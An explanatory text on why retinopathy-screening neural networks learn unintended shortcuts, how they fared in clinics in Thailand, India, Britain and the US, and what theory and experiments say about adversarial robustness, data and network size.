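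The random starting weights can affect how much a network relies on an unintended feature. Suppose that a haemorrhage feature φ₁ and a camera feature φ₂ have the same value in every training photograph. The gradient for each weight is (p − y) · φₖ, so both weights always change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays what it was at the start. One network might start with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 and finish with 2.5 and 1.5. Another might start with −0.5 and 0.5 and finish with 1.5 and 2.5. For a diseased eye in which both features equal 1, the weights add up to 4 in either network, and the predicted probability of disease is 98%. The two networks also give matching predictions for every other photograph from the old cameras. If a new camera reduces φ₂ to zero, the predicted probability for the diseased eye falls to 92% in the first network and 82% in the second.

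D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failures. The pneumonia network seems to be a case of structural failure, because the hospital provided real information about the training patients. Retraining it from a different random start should not help, since any network with a very low loss on those data will use the hospital. With underspecification, each copy may behave differently, so the researchers trained several copies of the same network and looked for differences.

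Researchers compared 50 copies of a standard image network that differed only in the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. On ordinary photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

For diabetic retinopathy, the researchers trained a network called Inception-V4 in much the same way as Krause and colleagues had trained theirs. They started from ImageNet parameters and trained ten copies on the eye photographs. The copies differed only in the random values used to start this last stage of training. The researchers tested all ten on a standard test set of 3,712 photographs and on 287 photographs from a type of camera that was absent from training.

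The ten networks scored nearly alike on the standard test set. Their AUCs varied more on the unfamiliar camera than on the standard set as a whole, and more than on most of the individual familiar camera types. A smaller test set produces some extra variation by itself, because chance fluctuations in an AUC shrink roughly with the square root of the number of photographs. They should be about 3.6 times as large on the unfamiliar camera's 287 photographs as on the standard set's 3,712. D'Amour and colleagues compared the two standard deviations with a test that accounts for this and found z = 2.47, with a one-sided p-value of 0.007. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about seven times in a thousand.

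A network is well calibrated if about 70% of the eyes to which it gives a 70% probability of disease have the disease, and likewise for other probabilities. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the unfamiliar one.

Calibration can matter a great deal to a clinic that refers everyone whose predicted probability is above a fixed threshold. If one network gives systematically higher probabilities than another on images from a new camera, the clinic could refer very different numbers of people depending on which network it uses, even if both have the same AUC.

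The test covered only one unfamiliar camera type and did not identify the features on which the ten networks differed. A similar test on ten networks for skin conditions was less conclusive. The networks' accuracy varied more on some skin types than it did overall, but this difference was statistically significant for only one skin type (p = 0.03).

Gulshan and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten networks, which should cancel out some of the differences caused by random starting weights but can't remove any shortcut that all ten learned.

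### What else a photograph of an eye contains

Fundus photographs contain much information unrelated to the camera or to lesions. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) describes networks trained on data from 284,335 patients to predict facts that experts had not thought were present, or measurable, in such photographs. On photographs of other patients, the networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 and estimated age to within 3.26 years. They identified smokers less well, with an AUC of 0.71. The networks used different parts of the eye for different predictions, such as the optic disc or the blood vessels.

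Ordinary training can therefore find these cues, but a retinopathy network may not use them. It might use age, for instance, if older patients in its training set more often had referable disease. Age would then be a shortcut only if that relationship differed among the patients the network later screened.

The way researchers assemble training data may create more obvious opportunities for a network to learn unintended features. *Managing Diabetic Retinopathy with Deep Learning* (Dey, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available collections of fundus photographs and describes differences in cameras, resolution, field of view and grading standards. If researchers combine several collections, a network could rely on which camera took an image, just as the pneumonia network relied on which hospital an image came from.

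### Planting a marker

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Look at What Matters*, tested whether retinopathy networks would learn to rely on an artificial marker. They added the marker to training photographs so that it correlated with disease of moderate or worse severity. In one version, the marker was in a corner of the photograph, outside the retina. In the other, it was at a fixed place on the retina. They then tested the networks on two collections not used in training, APTOS and DDR. In one test, the marker followed the training pattern, and in another they reversed the pattern.

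Researchers compared an ordinary network with one they had designed to grade severity from lesions in photographs of the retina. Their network measures how strongly parts of the retina match fourteen learned patterns and calculates the grade using only a weighted sum of those fourteen results. However, it learns the patterns from photographs labeled only with severity grades, without anyone marking the lesions.

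The table shows how well the networks agreed with the doctors' grades, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The measure penalises large grading errors more than small ones.

| Marker | Network | APTOS, same pattern | APTOS, reversed | DDR, same pattern | DDR, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the retina | Ordinary | 0.796 | 0.604 | 0.802 | 0.644 |
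| Outside the retina | Lesion-based | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| On the retina | Ordinary | 0.818 | 0.639 | 0.800 | 0.633 |
| On the retina | Lesion-based | 0.835 | 0.573 | 0.819 | 0.619 |

Reversing the pattern lowered the ordinary network's agreement by between 0.157 and 0.192, wherever the marker was placed. Agreement fell even more for a third network, which other researchers had developed to cope with unfamiliar collections. On DDR, the marker had also made the ordinary network look better than it was. Its agreement was about 0.68 without a marker and about 0.80 when the marker followed the training pattern.

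The marker in the corner did not affect the lesion-based network, mainly because the software discards any region not connected to the retina before grading. The network's focus on lesions had little to do with it. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same trained networks with a cruder filter that let most of the marker through, reversing the pattern lowered performance by 0.245 on APTOS and 0.333 on DDR.

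The filter can't remove a marker on the retina itself, and with the marker there, the lesion-based network's performance fell more than the ordinary network's on both collections. Adding the marker changed the lesion-based network's grade for about half of the photographs, compared with about a quarter for the ordinary network. Since only the fourteen patterns can influence the grade, some of these supposed lesion patterns must have come to respond to the marker. Zhang and colleagues had included a penalty for patterns that keep responding at the same spot. The penalty reduced the drop in performance on DDR from 0.329 to 0.199 but made hardly any difference on APTOS.

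None of these networks relied completely on the marker. A network that did would have scored below zero when the pattern was reversed, and the lowest score in the table is 0.573. The networks combined the marker with real signs of disease, which is a milder failure than the one in Shah and colleagues' pictures of digits and vehicles. An artificial marker is also easier to detect than most cues in a real collection, so networks may rely less on natural cues.

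## What happened when eye-screening systems reached clinics?

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by experimenting on stored photographs. Clinics take photographs with whatever camera and room they have, and screening can go wrong for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned, such as a slow internet connection. Studies from Thailand, India, Britain and the United States make it possible to separate some of these causes. The systems did very well in several of these studies.

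### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Google's first chance to try its retinopathy system in real clinics came in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take ten weeks to reply. The software could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

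*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses at eleven clinics used the system. It rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and some pictures were blurred or had dark areas. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated the nurses, especially when they could see no sign of disease in a photograph the system had rejected. The internet connection caused further delays. Each photograph took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

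None of these problems is a wrong diagnosis. A slow connection would delay any software that runs on distant computers, and photographs taken in a dark room are harder for people to read too. The rejections are partly a limit of the network's training, because it had learned mainly from good photographs, but they also result from a quality threshold that Google set on purpose as a safeguard. A network grading an unfamiliar kind of photograph may be confidently wrong, and the threshold turns some of those possible errors into extra appointments. The 2016 accuracy figures left out photographs that were not fully gradable, so they did not reflect these extra appointments.

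The remedy was a change in procedure and didn't require a new network. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team had eye specialists review ungradable photographs alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. She also found that nurses could confidently identify a positive case on the spot, which led to quicker referrals.

### How good were the diagnoses?

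Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening*, measured accuracy in a larger Thai trial of 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. The system produced a result during the patient's visit, and regional retina specialists then checked every photograph as a safety measure. Other retina specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

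For disease that threatened the patient's sight, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the specialists who checked the photographs. The system therefore found more of the dangerous cases with almost the same rate of false alarms, and the difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.024). Google helped to fund the trial, which excluded people already diagnosed with severe disease. Even so, this is a good result under ordinary working conditions, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network had learned mostly accidental features of its training clinics.

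The system referred 31.5% of the patients, but that figure includes people with ungradable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease.

### Many systems, the same photographs

In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (2021), Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues tested seven algorithms on 311,604 retinal photographs from 23,724 American veterans, taken in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. They invited 23 companies, including Google and IDx, the maker of the first retinopathy system authorised in the United States. Only five companies completed the study, on condition that nobody would learn which company made which algorithm. All seven algorithms had regulatory approval or were in clinical use somewhere.

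Sensitivity ranged from 50.98% to 85.90%, and specificity from 60.42% to 83.69%. These figures are much lower than Google's from 2016, but the task was harder. Veterans' hospitals refer patients with any retinopathy, so a single microaneurysm was enough for referral. The algorithms also had to flag patients whose photographs were ungradable.

That second requirement matters because ungradable photographs made up about 46% of everything the algorithms should have flagged in the two cities together. An algorithm could therefore get a low sensitivity largely by accepting bad photographs, whereas the Thai nurses were annoyed when photographs were rejected. Ungradable cases also distort the comparison between the cities. Lee and colleagues say that 29.95% of the Seattle group and 14.79% of the Atlanta group had retinopathy, but both figures include the ungradable cases. Without them, the shares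 are nearly the same, at 13.7% and 12.3%. Atlanta dilated every patient's pupils and trained its technicians to retake bad pictures, and only 2.47% of its cases were ungradable, compared with 16.23% in Seattle.

A smaller test avoids this problem. Specialists regraded 735 cases without seeing the original grades, and the researchers then looked at gradable photographs by severity. The hospitals' own graders had caught every case of moderate or worse disease. Three of the algorithms did about as well. Algorithm A, however, found only 74.42% of the proliferative cases, the most advanced kind. (The percentage and its p-value match 11 misses in 43 cases, so the exact rate is uncertain.)

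Lee and colleagues suspect that some companies trained on too narrow a range of patients, which would make those misses a failure of learned features. They could not check, because most of the companies keep their training details secret. Bad lighting can't explain the misses, because the experts could read the same photographs, and internet problems can't either, because each algorithm ran on its own workstation. A high threshold may have contributed, since algorithm A also had the highest specificity, but new blood vessels and bleeding should score well above any sensible threshold.

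Results varied in India too. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes a test of several systems for government clinics, in which sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.74% and specificity from 14.25% to 96.01%. The system with the best overall accuracy found only 68.3% of the cases.

Results from London were much better. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison of eight European-approved systems on 201,438 routine screening visits.

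| What the systems had to do | Range across the eight systems |
| --- | --- |
| Flag proliferative disease | 95.8% to 99.5% |
| Flag moderate to severe disease without new vessels | 96.7% to 99.8% |
| Flag any referable disease | 83.7% to 98.7% |
| Wrongly flag an eye with no disease | 4.3% to 61.4% |

The human graders who normally look at the photographs first found 96.4% of the active proliferative cases, so even the weakest system did about as well. Each system also performed nearly the same for patients of different ages, sexes, ethnic groups and incomes, usually within two percentage points. If a system had relied heavily on a feature that predicts disease in only one of those groups, its performance should have differed more between them.

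The systems differed mostly in how often they raised false alarms. In the English programme, people would still grade every photograph that the software flagged, so each false alarm would take up a grader's time. The programme screens 2.2 million patients each year. Graders would not have to review about 1.7 million of them with the best system, but only 572,000 with the worst.

### A system made of lesion detectors

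Google let its network learn its own features. IDx-DR, another company's product, uses separate detectors for specific lesions such as microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates, and a second algorithm combines their outputs into a decision. The detectors can still learn unintended features, but a doctor can check whether each one responds to the lesion it is supposed to detect.

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy without a doctor interpreting the result. The trial behind the decision involved 900 people at ten primary-care sites, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. Michael Abràmoff, an eye doctor at the University of Iowa, led the trial and also headed IDx. For more-than-mild retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above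 the FDA's thresholds of 85% and 82.5%. These figures are lower than Google's from 2016, but the patients and reference diagnoses were different, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better.

The FDA has since cleared two more systems, EyeArt in 2020 and Aeye-DS. Google's system received European approval through its sister company Verily in 2018, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. Retinal Physician does not list it among the three systems cleared in the United States.

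In studies from 2017 and 2018, Stephanie Lynch, Abhay Shah and colleagues tested whether the two-stage design also resists adversarial examples. They reported that networks trained on whole photographs were easier to mislead than a system built from lesion detectors. Abràmoff was one of the researchers and had a financial interest in the result, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

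Detectors that look at small patches may be somewhat harder to attack, because in the linear explanation the attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the number of pixel values. That advantage was a factor of 518 for a whole photograph, but it is only 52 for a patch of 30 by 30 pixels. Even so, the patch has 2,700 values, slightly fewer than a CIFAR-10 picture, and attackers fool ordinary CIFAR-10 networks practically every time, so a small input is not enough protection. The detectors would also have to respond to visible features of the lesion, such as its darkness and shape, instead of faint patterns around it.

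The second stage may protect a patient better against missed disease than against a false diagnosis. An attacker has to keep the detector from finding all ten haemorrhages to hide the disease in an eye that has ten, but a few false detections could be enough to make a healthy eye look diseased.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with planted markers is a reason for caution here, because their lesion-based network picked up a marker on the retina even more readily than an ordinary network did. However, their network learned lesion patterns from severity grades alone, and detectors trained on named lesions have less freedom to learn something else. A convincing test would attack both stages together, for the same reason that Carlini and Wagner attacked classifiers and detectors together.

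### Other cameras and other eyes

D'Amour and colleagues found that ten nearly identical networks disagreed more on photographs from a camera they had not trained on. In practice, more than the camera model often changes. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System Developed on Mydriatic Retinal Images* (2022) is about a commercial system that the Singapore Eye Research Institute developed on hospital photographs of dilated eyes. In India, field workers with little training went from house to house and photographed undilated eyes with a handheld camera. In photographs of 20,489 eyes, the system correctly labelled only 62.69% of those with referable disease. About 30% of the eyes it labelled referable actually had referable disease.

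Several things had changed at once, so the result can't be blamed on the learned features alone. A small pupil lets in less light, and a handheld picture may not show the lesion. But the system also graded about 35% of the ungradable photographs as if they were readable. The safeguard that caused so much trouble in Thailand by rejecting photographs was here accepting ones it should have rejected, so a patient with an unreadable photograph could go home with a clean result.

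Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025) review a decade of research on these networks in *From Retinal Pixels to Patients*. They report that performance dropped sharply when researchers trained a network on one public collection of images and tested it on another, and they think high scores sometimes reflected the make of camera or the lighting instead of the disease. This is the best evidence that the shortcuts seen in the laboratory also occur in eye screening, though it comes from stored collections and not from clinics.

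Google's system seems to work better in new places. On stored photographs from Thailand, taken with about a dozen models of camera, it had a sensitivity of 96.9% for moderate or worse disease. At two sites in India, where every photograph came from a single model of camera, the first of two versions had sensitivities of 88.9% and 92.1%. The camera may not be the reason for the gap, because some of the Thai photographs came from the same model and the patients were different. All three figures are still far above 62.69%, and it probably helped that the training photographs came from a variety of clinics. A Chinese system also did reasonably well in an evaluation of 47,000 patients, with a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 92.5%, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025).

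### After 600,000 patients

The largest deployment with published results is in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where Aravind Eye Hospitals has used Google's system to screen more than 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 patients screened at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023 with three makes of camera. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph.

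For severe or proliferative disease, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded four of the 146 patients with disease this advanced as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so all 146 were referred. Brant and colleagues estimate that the system has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease. Without treatment, half of the eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years.

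The system missed none of the 146 cases, but its true miss rate could still be above zero. A rate of 2% would produce no misses in a sample of this size about one time in twenty, and 2% of 22,200 is more than 400 people. The sample also left out photographs the three graders could not agree on, which were probably the hardest. For sight-threatening disease more broadly, including macular oedema, the system failed to refer 3.7% of patients. Most of the researchers worked for Google or Verily, though they used outside graders.

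Part of this safety comes from rejecting photographs, since patients whose photographs can't be graded are also referred. The system rejected 20.9% of photographs, about the same share as in Thailand, while the graders rejected 13.1%. At least 351 of the 947 photographs the system rejected were therefore good enough for a doctor to read, but still led to referrals. The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people, perhaps because older patients more often have cloudy lenses and pupils that don't open fully, though the researchers had no pictures of the front of the eye to check this.

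AI screening can also lead more patients to have their eyes examined and attend follow-up appointments, a benefit that sensitivity doesn't measure. In a randomised trial that Retinal Physician cites, every young person with diabetes who was offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those who got an ordinary referral. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that patients with AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist follow-up. A somewhat less accurate test may therefore find more disease if more patients take it.

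A system's performance can change in the years after approval. Clinics buy new cameras, the mix of patients shifts, and companies release software updates that can accidentally make the system worse. Brant and colleagues believe theirs was the first large study of this kind for any approved AI device in ophthalmology, and they want every company to publish such figures.

Monitoring has to cover a fairly large number of patients to be useful. The Indian sample contained about eight patients with severe or proliferative disease per quarter. If the system's sensitivity for these patients fell from 97% to 85%, graders would see about one undergraded case a quarter instead of one a year, and they could need a long time to be sure that anything had changed.

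## Does more data or a larger network solve the problem?

Adversarial examples do not require a large network or a large training set. Linear classifiers with one weight per pixel have them, and so did malware detectors that counted about 100 keywords. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) attacked networks with only two convolutional layers and about 50,000 parameters, and found clear differences in robustness depending on whether the networks had trained on attacked pictures. Scale, though a popular explanation, therefore can't be the basic reason that networks fail.

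More data and more parameters could plausibly help, but they don't guarantee robustness. Ordinary accuracy usually improves with both, and two mathematical results suggest that robustness needs more of each than ordinary accuracy does. But these are only minimum requirements, and some networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures have no robust accuracy.

### One example can be enough, until someone attacks

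*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many training examples a classifier needs with and without an attacker. In its main model, applied here to photographs of eyes, each photograph is a list of d numbers. The average for diseased eyes is a list θ, the average for healthy eyes is −θ, and every number has independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. The overall size of θ is about √d, so a typical entry is about +1 or −1.

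The simplest training uses one labelled photograph as the list of weights, with the signs reversed if the eye in that photograph is healthy. The linear classifier then answers "diseased" if the weighted total for a new photograph is positive. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this classifier will very probably be wrong at most 1% of the time if σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4).

With d = 10,000 and σ = 5, a single number gives the right diagnosis only 58% of the time, but the total for a new diseased eye averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is almost always positive. If an attacker changes every number by 0.5, a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise, in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. Weights that matched the true difference between the classes would have a size of about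 1, but these come from one noisy photograph and have an average size of about 4. The total therefore falls by about 20,000, to about −10,000, and almost every diagnosis is wrong.

Averaging several photographs removes much of the noise from the weights. The same arithmetic gives about 29% accuracy under this attack with four examples, and more than 99% with ten.

In general, if the attacker can change each number by a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as

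ε² · √d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any classifier gets almost half of the attacked photographs wrong on average, about the same as guessing.

In the proof, the attacker uses the training examples to calculate a best estimate of θ, then subtracts it from every diseased eye and adds it to every healthy one. When there are few examples, the estimate is small in every entry, so the change stays within ε. But it removes all the information the examples give about the difference between the classes. The same change works against every classifier trained on those examples. This may be another reason why attacks transfer, though they also transfer between networks that share no training examples.

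In this model, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' example with weak features, some classifier is both accurate and robust, and more examples would make it possible to find it.

Their experiments suggest that real pictures are at least partly like this. They trained networks on larger and larger parts of a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, and ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. So more photographs might still have helped Google's retinopathy network against attacks, even though its performance levelled off at around 60,000. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network learned to classify the training pictures correctly under attack, but got only 47% of new pictures right when they were attacked.

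The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of picture and the design of the network. In a second model, every pixel is either black or white. A linear classifier again needs many examples to be robust, but a network that first rounds each pixel to black or white needs only one example, because rounding undoes the attack. Adding a similar step helped with handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A fundus photograph has many intermediate shades, so rounding would probably not help there either.

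The extra photographs don't all need a doctor's grade. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the loss under attack into two parts. The first measures whether the answer is right, which requires a label. The second measures only whether the answer stays the same when the picture changes slightly, so an eye-screening company could use ungraded photographs for it. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) shows that more data can sometimes reduce an adversarially trained model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

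### A smooth fit needs many parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, looked at the size of the network. They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest rate at which the output changes as the input moves. Suppose the right answers are +1 and −1. If L is 1, going from one to the other takes a move of at least 2. If L is 40, a move of 0.05 can be enough. (Distances are on a scale where a typical input has a size of about 1.)

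For a network with p parameters that closely fits n examples with d values each, they proved that, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ √( n · d / p )

A network can fit n labels with about n parameters, but L is then at least √d. To keep L close to 1, it needs about n · d parameters. This result holds under three conditions.

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a limited slope has nearly the same value for most inputs. Points on a high-dimensional sphere meet this condition, and so do mixtures of such groups.
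- The labels contain random errors, and the network fits the training labels more closely than even a perfect rule could, so it has partly memorised the errors.
- The output depends smoothly on the parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.

The argument is short if the labels are random and the fit is exact.

1. Take one function with a slope of at most L. Because it is nearly constant over most inputs, it can't be +1 for a large share of them and −1 for another large share. For at least one of the two labels, the chance that it gives that value on a random input is at most about e^(−d/L²).
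2. The chance that it fits all n examples is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions.
4. For any of these functions to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, e^p must be at least about as large as e^(nd/L²). So p must be at least about nd/L², which is the formula above in another form.

Google's team collected 128,175 fundus photographs, each with 268,203 values. Multiplying the two gives about 34 billion, the number of parameters that robustness would require. The network had 22 million, so by this count L would have to be at least about 40. But the photographs may vary along far fewer dimensions than the number of values in each one. If the effective dimension were 20, close to the estimates for natural photographs, the product would be only about 2.6 million, and the network would have been more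 than large enough. The product would equal the network's 22 million parameters at about 172 dimensions. Whether the network was too small to be robust therefore depends on the effective dimension of eye photographs, which nobody has measured.

Even an estimate of that number might not settle the question because, as Bubeck and Sellke point out, a small, tightly packed set of inputs behaves as if it had more dimensions. A 20-dimensional sphere with a radius of 0.1 counts as having 20/0.1² = 2,000 dimensions, which would raise the requirement to about 256 million parameters.

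Bubeck and Sellke made a similar calculation for ImageNet, which they called highly speculative. They assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of values in a picture, and estimated that a robust network would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. But Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension. With that dimension and 14 million pictures, the estimate falls to 560 million parameters, which some of those networks already had.

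For handwritten digits, the prediction was closer to the experimental results. The formula gives 1 million to 10 million parameters if the effective dimension is 15 to 150. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

The theorem gives only a minimum size, and a network above that size is not necessarily smooth. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function with about n · d parameters that stores every training example and places a smooth bump around each one, with a height equal to its label. This function fits the training data robustly, but its output is zero for a new photograph far from all the stored ones. L is also only the slope at the function's steepest place, which may be far from any real photograph, so the theorem does not establish that most photographs have adversarial examples.

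Engineers can also avoid the second condition by stopping training before the network fits the errors in the labels. Google's team stopped training when performance on the tuning set peaked, so the law may not apply to its network. Training a small network to copy a large one gets around the law only if the large network is exponentially big.

Mathematicians are still working out the conditions under which the law of robustness holds. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) consider other kinds of data, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) considers two-layer networks with no limit on the size of their parameters.

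### What adversarial training has achieved

The 47% robust accuracy in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment was the best published result for CIFAR-10 in 2018. The collection has only 50,000 training pictures, so later teams used image-generating networks to make millions more. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much these extra pictures and larger networks help. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the results with the formula

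loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other constants come from the measurements, and some of them depend on the quality of the generated pictures.

Judging by the formula, earlier teams had made their networks too large and trained them on too few pictures. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures, beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million parameters, by about one percentage point for the same amount of computation. The team's best network reached 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, with changes to each value limited to 8/255.

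The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, which is also the estimated human level. Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation that the study's best network needed.

To find out why accuracy might stop at 90%, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of these 2,629 pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. On 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

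Three people from one team are a small sample, but the result weakens the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the right answer. The attack targeted a robust network, which may be why it produced changes that people could recognise. A similar problem could arise in eye screening if a faint microaneurysm were only six brightness steps darker than the retina around it, because an attacker allowed eight steps could erase it. Adversarial training with that limit would then require the network to diagnose disease in a photograph that no longer shows any sign of it.

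RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained entries on the leaderboard with ordinary networks. The newest entries date from 2024. The table also includes AdvXL, a larger network from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). AdvXL has a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion pictures from the web. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

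| Pictures and largest change per value | Network | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of a network without adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best on RobustBench | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL | 71.0% | 83.9% | 91.00% |

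Scale helps when the network also trains against attacks. The gain from AdvXL is large, and small networks do much worse. Two established methods that *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses for comparison reach only about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network. But even the best network on CIFAR-10, one of the easiest datasets in the field, gets a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack.

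### What it costs

Most adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures than ordinary networks are. The best ordinary networks often have a different design, so Bunzel also compared networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss in accuracy on ordinary pictures was 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10, 8.5 for ImageNet and 17.5 for CIFAR-100. About half of the networks were compared with a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. When Bunzel included only exact matches, the average loss for CIFAR-100 fell to 14.0 points, and the other two hardly changed.

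A clinic would have to weigh this loss against the risk of an attack. Any loss of ordinary accuracy would affect patients every day, including in clinics that nobody ever attacks. (How large the loss would be for a retinopathy network is uncertain, because these figures come from everyday photographs with many more classes.)

Adversarial training also takes much more computation than ordinary training. With a ten-step attack, each training step on CIFAR-10 takes about nine times as much as usual, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Wang and colleagues cite 3 to 30 times for the training as a whole. They made AdvXL practical by training first on small pictures with weak attacks, then briefly on full-sized pictures with stronger attacks. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the pictures in the first stage cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5%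 to 52.5%.

The protection also depends on the kind of attack used in training. AdvXL was trained only against attacks that limit the change in each value. Wang and colleagues also tested it against attacks that limit the sum of all the changes. They set the limit at 75, which allows an attacker to switch 75 values from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. AdvXL's robust accuracy was 46.7% against these attacks, compared with 71.0% against the kind used in training. The 46.7% was still about 13 points above the previous best result for this attack, so some of the robustness carried over.

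*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit for visible changes to pictures. Three networks trained on pictures covered by partly transparent geometric patterns learned to cope with new arrangements of the patterns, but not with new colours.

Robustness also does not make a network group pictures as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of robust ImageNet networks.

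### Are large vision models more robust?

AdvXL is unusual because most large vision models are never trained against attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They tested the models on pictures with random changes, geometric patterns, added objects, or blur and similar damage, and on artistic versions of the objects. They chose these changes without using the models' gradients, and most were easy to see. For each kind of change, they took the pictures a model had classified correctly and measured the share it got wrong after the change.

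On average, the share fell by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training pictures, and by about 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. These two figures partly measure the same improvement, because the larger models also tended to have more training data. If the data trend continued, errors would disappear only at about 4 × 10¹⁷ pictures, more than ten million times the largest collection in the study.

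The choice of training pictures mattered too. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed on only 10.3% of the changed pictures. Two models trained on about 155 times as many pictures did almost as well. Six people classified pictures with some of the most damaging patterns and were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty.

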